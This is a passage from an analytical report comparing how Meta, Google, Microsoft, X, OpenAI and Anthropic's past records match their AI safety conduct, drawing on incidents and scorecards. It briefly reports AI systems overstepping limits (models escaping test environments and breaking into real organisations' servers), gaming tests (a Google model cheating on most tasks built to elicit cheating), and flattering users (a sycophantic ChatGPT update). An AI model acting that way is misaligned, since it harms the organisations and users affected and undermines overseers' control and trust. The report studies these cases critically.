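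In July Song was one of more than 1,100 employees of AI companies who signed a statement asking the US government to create a way to slow AI development, Platformer reports. By then she was Meta's vice president of AI research. Her signature is weak evidence that senior people at Meta can disagree with Zuckerberg in public, which doesn't fit well with the claim that the company's culture suppresses warnings.

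Meta has cut staff who review the risks of its products while hiring people to secure its AI agents. It doesn't publish how many people work on the safety of its frontier models, so outsiders can't tell whether the total has risen. The evidence partly supports the prediction, more so for ordinary product risks than for catastrophic ones.

### How the seven predictions turned out

A verdict in this table is firm if new evidence is unlikely to change it. A prediction can have a firm verdict even if it could have been made without the platform record.

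| Prediction | Verdict | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| AI products reach minors before the safeguards are ready | Supported | Firm: reporters, outside testers and Meta's own staff all found serious failures |
| Managers override internal warnings that would cost growth | Partly supported up to September 2025, unknown since | Moderate: internal messages support it, but some are second-hand and managers accepted some warnings |
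| Fixes follow outside exposure | Partly supported | Weak to moderate: Meta is nearly always under criticism, and outsiders rarely see the problems it fixes unprompted |
| Safety claims are rosier than independent measurements | Mixed: supported by the Muse launch, mostly contradicted by the 2026 reports | Weak: outsiders can't see the tests that Meta doesn't publish |
| Meta releases models quickly and in ways that are hard to reverse | Supported for 2023–2025, not for Muse Spark | Firm about the past, weak about the future, because Meta could open a stronger model at any time |
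| Meta resists binding outside rules | Supported | Firm: its lobbying and public statements point the same way, though some rivals also resist |
| Meta cuts safety teams when priorities change | Partly supported: it cut risk reviewers but hired AI security researchers | Weak: Meta doesn't publish staff numbers for frontier AI safety |

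## Did the histories of Google, Microsoft and X foreshadow their AI conduct?

Several of the seven predictions came true for Meta, at least in part. That supports the critics only if they came true less often for companies with a better platform record or none. Google, Microsoft and X have all run social platforms and now offer AI products, so they allow some comparison with Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic became leading AI developers without a social media past, and Meta's critics usually leave them out.

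### Google

Google owns YouTube and, like Meta, earns most of its money from advertising. It was Meta's co-defendant in Los Angeles. Google plans to appeal that verdict and says YouTube is "a responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site", KIOS reports. In 2019, Google had already agreed to pay $170 million over allegations by the FTC and New York State that YouTube had illegally collected children's data.

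Google's best-known AI failure came in February 2024, when its Gemini chatbot drew black and Asian people for users who had asked for German soldiers of 1943. Google stopped it from drawing people at all, and explained that it had tuned the tool to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The fault came from a clumsy attempt to avoid giving offence. Google's record would have led people to expect a different failure, with its AI exploiting children's data or chasing attention, as critics said YouTube's recommendations did. The Gemini failure does fit a vaguer forecast, that Google would launch before it had tested enough, but so would almost any failed launch.

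Google was also late with safety documents. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days later. Google said the first release was only experimental, but 60 British politicians later accused it of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul. Meta seems to have taken 20 days to publish its report on Muse Spark. Nothing in YouTube's history points to this sort of delay, and Google and Meta were both trying to catch up with rivals at the time.

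Competition also explains an earlier change at Google. By 2021 it had an advanced chatbot, LaMDA, which it kept from the public partly to protect its reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, less than ten weeks later. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that a Google executive had overruled a risk assessment in which her staff said Bard wasn't ready. The executive disputed that account. Google had the same advertising business and much the same YouTube record before and after ChatGPT, so neither can explain why it stopped being cautious.

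### Microsoft

Microsoft has owned the professional network LinkedIn since 2016, but LinkedIn has had no scandal comparable to Facebook's role in Myanmar or Instagram's treatment of teenagers. One of Microsoft's early chatbots is a more useful precedent.

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users taught it to post racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research, apologised and said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

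Seven years later Microsoft put a chatbot built on an OpenAI model into its search engine, Bing. In long conversations it threatened some users, and it told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him. Microsoft said very long sessions could confuse the model, and it limited people to five exchanges per session.

The technical faults were different, because Bing's chatbot didn't learn from its users as Tay had. But both times Microsoft found out how its chatbot behaved only after the public had started using it, and then acted within days. Microsoft's handling of Tay was therefore a fair guide to its later conduct, good and bad. Tay was itself an AI product, though, so the comparison shows that a company's AI record can predict its AI conduct, which Meta's defenders needn't dispute.

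Microsoft's practice since then has been mixed. In March 2023 it laid off a team that worked on AI ethics in its products, though it kept other responsible AI staff. In 2024 it announced Recall, a feature that takes frequent screenshots so that an AI can search them. Security researchers showed that an attacker could easily read the screenshots, and Microsoft postponed the launch by months and made the feature optional. Microsoft again fixed a problem after outsiders exposed it, but it did so before most customers could use the product.

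### X

The critics' argument works best for X. Elon Musk bought the company, then called Twitter, in October 2022 and dismissed about half its staff within weeks. Australia's online safety regulator later reported that X had cut the number of engineers working on trust and safety by 80%. Musk founded the AI developer xAI in 2023 and merged it with X in March 2025. xAI trains its chatbot, Grok, on X's posts, and Grok answers people publicly on X.

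At the end of 2022, a forecaster could reasonably have expected an AI company run by Musk to employ few safety staff and set loose rules. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic messages. xAI apologised and said that a faulty update had made Grok echo X users' posts, including extremist ones, for 16 hours. So hateful posts on X contributed directly to Grok's failure. The argument about Meta and biological weapons has no such direct link. A day after Grok's posts, xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, without publishing a safety report.

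Around the new year, X users discovered that Grok would undress people, including children, in photographs they gave it. Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children, according to an estimate in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, counts all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material, although the estimate covers sexualised images generally. Even so, nobody has documented anything on this scale involving Meta's chatbots.

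The company first blamed its users, warning that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences. Eleven days later it said it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Reporters then found that the separate Grok app would still make such pictures, which people could post on X. Like Meta's first changes to its chatbots, the fix came only after the problem was exposed, and it solved only part of it.

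Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026, and regulators in Britain and the EU opened investigations. By October, Britain's regulator, Ofcom (2026), had gathered its evidence but hadn't yet decided whether X had broken the law. During the investigation, Ofcom found that users could still view some pornography on X without proving they were adults, and X then fixed this. xAI also stopped British users from making or viewing pornography in the Grok app, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026). The EU's investigation was still open in December. Vergnolle notes that X didn't assess Grok in any of its three reports to the EU on the platform's risks.

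X's platform record under Musk predicted its AI conduct well, probably because he controlled both the platform and the AI work. Twitter had a large safety operation before he arrived, so its older record would have predicted better conduct. This gives some support to critics who blame Zuckerberg personally for Meta's conduct, since he has controlled the company throughout.

Musk's record is also a reason not to trust what founders say about AI. He helped found OpenAI out of concern about the technology, signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and supported SB 1047, the California bill that Meta opposed. Yank-Jacobs counted early public worry in favour of Altman and Amodei, but that standard would have wrongly predicted that Musk would run one of the most careful developers.

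### Developers with no social media past

OpenAI had no social network until it launched Sora, a video app, in September 2025, and Anthropic has never had one. Yet both had testing incidents in 2026 at least as serious as Meta's. Financial Express reports that OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models entered the systems of three real organisations. Meta's incident came from an outside tester's mistake, which the tester described as similar to flaws that other developers had disclosed. OpenAI's was worse in one way, because the models found their own way out of the test environment.

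Families have also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to suicides and a fatal overdose, and the Future of Life Institute lists similar claims against Google. These are allegations, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will talk to many people who are already in danger. But they concern AI harm to consumers, the area where Meta should stand out most clearly if its social media record predicts its AI conduct.

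One case at OpenAI closely matches the second prediction about Meta, that managers would override their staff's warnings. About a dozen OpenAI employees reportedly thought that a user's conversations showed an imminent risk of serious harm to others and recommended telling the Canadian police. OpenAI allegedly declined and only banned the account. Eight months later the user killed eight people. OpenAI at first defended its decision, then apologised and made it easier for staff to refer users to the police. Contacting the police about private conversations also has drawbacks, so the decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. If Meta had made the same decision, critics would surely have cited its record on Instagram.

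OpenAI has also made a mistake that looks a lot like a social media company's. In April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people and agree with them too readily. OpenAI said it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up ratings. Some testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in trials liked it. It withdrew the update within days.

A company can evidently develop an incentive to please its users without having run a news feed. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in 2026, which could strengthen that incentive. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and doesn't admit users under 18, so it has had fewer opportunities to harm teenagers. That is partly a choice, and Anthropic deserves credit for it, but it makes the company a poor comparison for judging how Meta treats teenagers.

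Developers with no record of running platforms have also failed to keep their promises about catastrophic risk. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### What the outside scores measure

Lists of incidents favour companies that nobody investigates. Scorecards partly avoid this bias by using the same questions for every company, but they mostly measure what companies publish.

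| Developer | White House commitments, evidence to end of 2024 | Transparency Index, 2025 (out of 100) | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 46 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 35 | C |
| Google | 76.7% | 41 | C |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | Declined to take part | Not graded |
| Meta | 66.7% | 31 | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 14 | F |

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting their weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them. The average score was 53.3%. Meta scored lowest of the signatories in the table but higher than most of the signatories outside it, including Nvidia and IBM, which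 have no social media scandals.

Meta and ten other companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average score was 17%. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of the required security, so Meta may have had good security and not disclosed it. Meta was also giving away its best models at the time, so it had fewer secrets to protect, though it still had to guard each model until its release.

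The study's scoring could also be generous. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms stops it from detecting some abuse. They say they gave credit for useful steps even if a company also did things that conflicted with them. A company with a bad platform record could therefore score well without having improved.

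*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 questions to measure only what developers disclose, including their training data, energy use and customers as well as their safety tests. A developer could score badly by withholding information such as its energy use and still test its models thoroughly. The average score was about 41, and Meta scored 31, which was 29 points lower than the year before.

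Part of that fall reflects a harder test, in which Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 questions unchanged. But every company faced the new questions, and Google lost only 6 points and Anthropic 5. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Meta ranked in the bottom two of the six companies scored every year, down from first in 2023. Most of Meta's platform record already existed when Meta ranked first, so the record can't explain the fall. The 2025 score is for Llama 4, released a year before Meta's long report on Muse Spark, and may no longer describe the company well.

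The AI Safety Index is the most recent of the three and the most relevant to catastrophic risk. Seven experts graded nine developers in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Each expert decided how to weigh the evidence, and the Future of Life Institute averaged their grades. The institute can't verify what companies say about themselves. Its own views also affect the results a little, since one of the 37 measures is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence for now.

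Meta got a D- for current harms and a C- for its safety framework. These grades fit the idea that its platform record predicts consumer AI harm better than it predicts how the company will manage catastrophic risk. But the experts gave Meta a failing grade on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that might exceed human abilities. No developer got more than a D+ in that category.

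The current-harms grade is also an imperfect test of the critics' argument, because the evidence the experts received about Meta included the $375 million New Mexico verdict over its social networks. If Meta's treatment of teenagers on Instagram lowered its AI grade, it is partly circular to use that grade to show that Meta's record on Instagram predicted its AI conduct.

The order can change quickly. In December 2025 the same index ranked xAI fourth and Meta sixth, as Fortune (2025) reported. By July xAI had fallen to seventh and Meta had risen to fourth. Their platform records had changed very little, but Meta had published a more detailed framework and xAI had, for the first time, failed to answer the institute's questions.

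Ratings of consumer AI harm offer a rougher comparison. In 2025 Common Sense Media rated Meta AI an unacceptable risk for young people, Gemini a high risk, ChatGPT a moderate risk and Claude a minimal risk. It later criticised Grok even more harshly. Critics of social media would expect this order. However, when the group tested how the chatbots other than Grok handled teenagers' mental health problems, it judged all four unsafe.

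Independent tests of AI models gave mixed results for Google. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarises tests of many developers' AI agents, published by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026. One Google model cheated on 62.8% of the tasks designed to elicit cheating, while OpenAI's best model cheated on 0.8%. Yet two other Google models were the best at resisting hidden instructions from attackers. YouTube's history can't explain both results, and a single score for a whole company hides differences like these between models and between kinds of danger.

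### Record against conduct

| Company | Its history | Its AI conduct | How well they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Exposed teenagers to known risks and often fixed problems late | Repeated this with chatbots, but reported many bad results for its most capable models | Well for consumer AI harm, poorly so far for catastrophic risk |
| Google | YouTube held young users' attention and collected children's data | An image generator that overcorrected for bias, and late safety documents | Poorly |
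| Microsoft | Released Tay without foreseeing how people would abuse it | Bing's chatbot misbehaved in long conversations, and Microsoft quickly limited it | Fairly well, but Tay was itself an AI product |
| X | Musk cut safety staff and loosened the rules | Grok's antisemitic posts and sexualised images | Very well, with the same owner and partly the same product |
| OpenAI | No social network before 2025 | A break-in during testing, claims of harm to users and a reported warning that managers overruled | No record to match, but similar failures |
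| Anthropic | No social network | Break-ins during testing and a weaker promise to pause, but the best safety grade | No record to match |

The grades in the AI Safety Index seem to support the critics more than these cases do. Among the five American developers in the index, the two without a platform record came first and second, followed by Google, Meta and xAI. If platform history had nothing to do with the grades, those two would still have taken the top two places by chance one time in ten.

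The pattern disappears when the other developers join the comparison. Mistral of France and DeepSeek of China have never run a large social network, and both scored lower than xAI. On the index's scale, where a C is 2.0 and a D is 1.0, Google, Meta and xAI average 1.33. Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and the Chinese developer Z.ai average 1.32. (This leaves out Alibaba, which has owned a large share of the social network Weibo. Counting it with the second group lowers that average to 1.25.)

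The American companies are arguably a better reference class for Meta, because Mistral and DeepSeek have fewer resources and work under different laws. But only two of the American developers have no platform record, and both were founded by people worried about AI safety. Their higher grades may reflect why they were founded or whom they hired, and have nothing to do with social media.

The three American platform companies could provide a more specific test. Suppose someone in early 2023 had ranked X's platform record worst, Meta's next and Google's best, and had predicted the same order for AI safety. The 2026 grades would have matched that forecast, but three companies can finish in only six orders, so a random guess would also have been right one time in six. If a modest link between platform records and AI safety would make the forecast right one time in three, its success has a likelihood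 ratio of 2, which would raise a 30% belief in such a link to about 46%.

Even this is too generous, because nobody seems to have made the forecast in advance. Anyone ranking the companies' records today already knows about Grok and could easily judge X's earlier conduct more harshly because of it. The companies' AI failures also aren't independent, since several developers had similar flaws in their test environments and all are racing for the same customers.

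Hindsight can also influence which parts of a company's history get compared. Someone who wanted these histories to look reassuring could have picked Google's reluctance to release LaMDA, Microsoft's quick withdrawal of Tay and Musk's support for SB 1047. None of these would have led anyone to expect Bard's hurried launch, Bing's threats or Grok's pictures of children.
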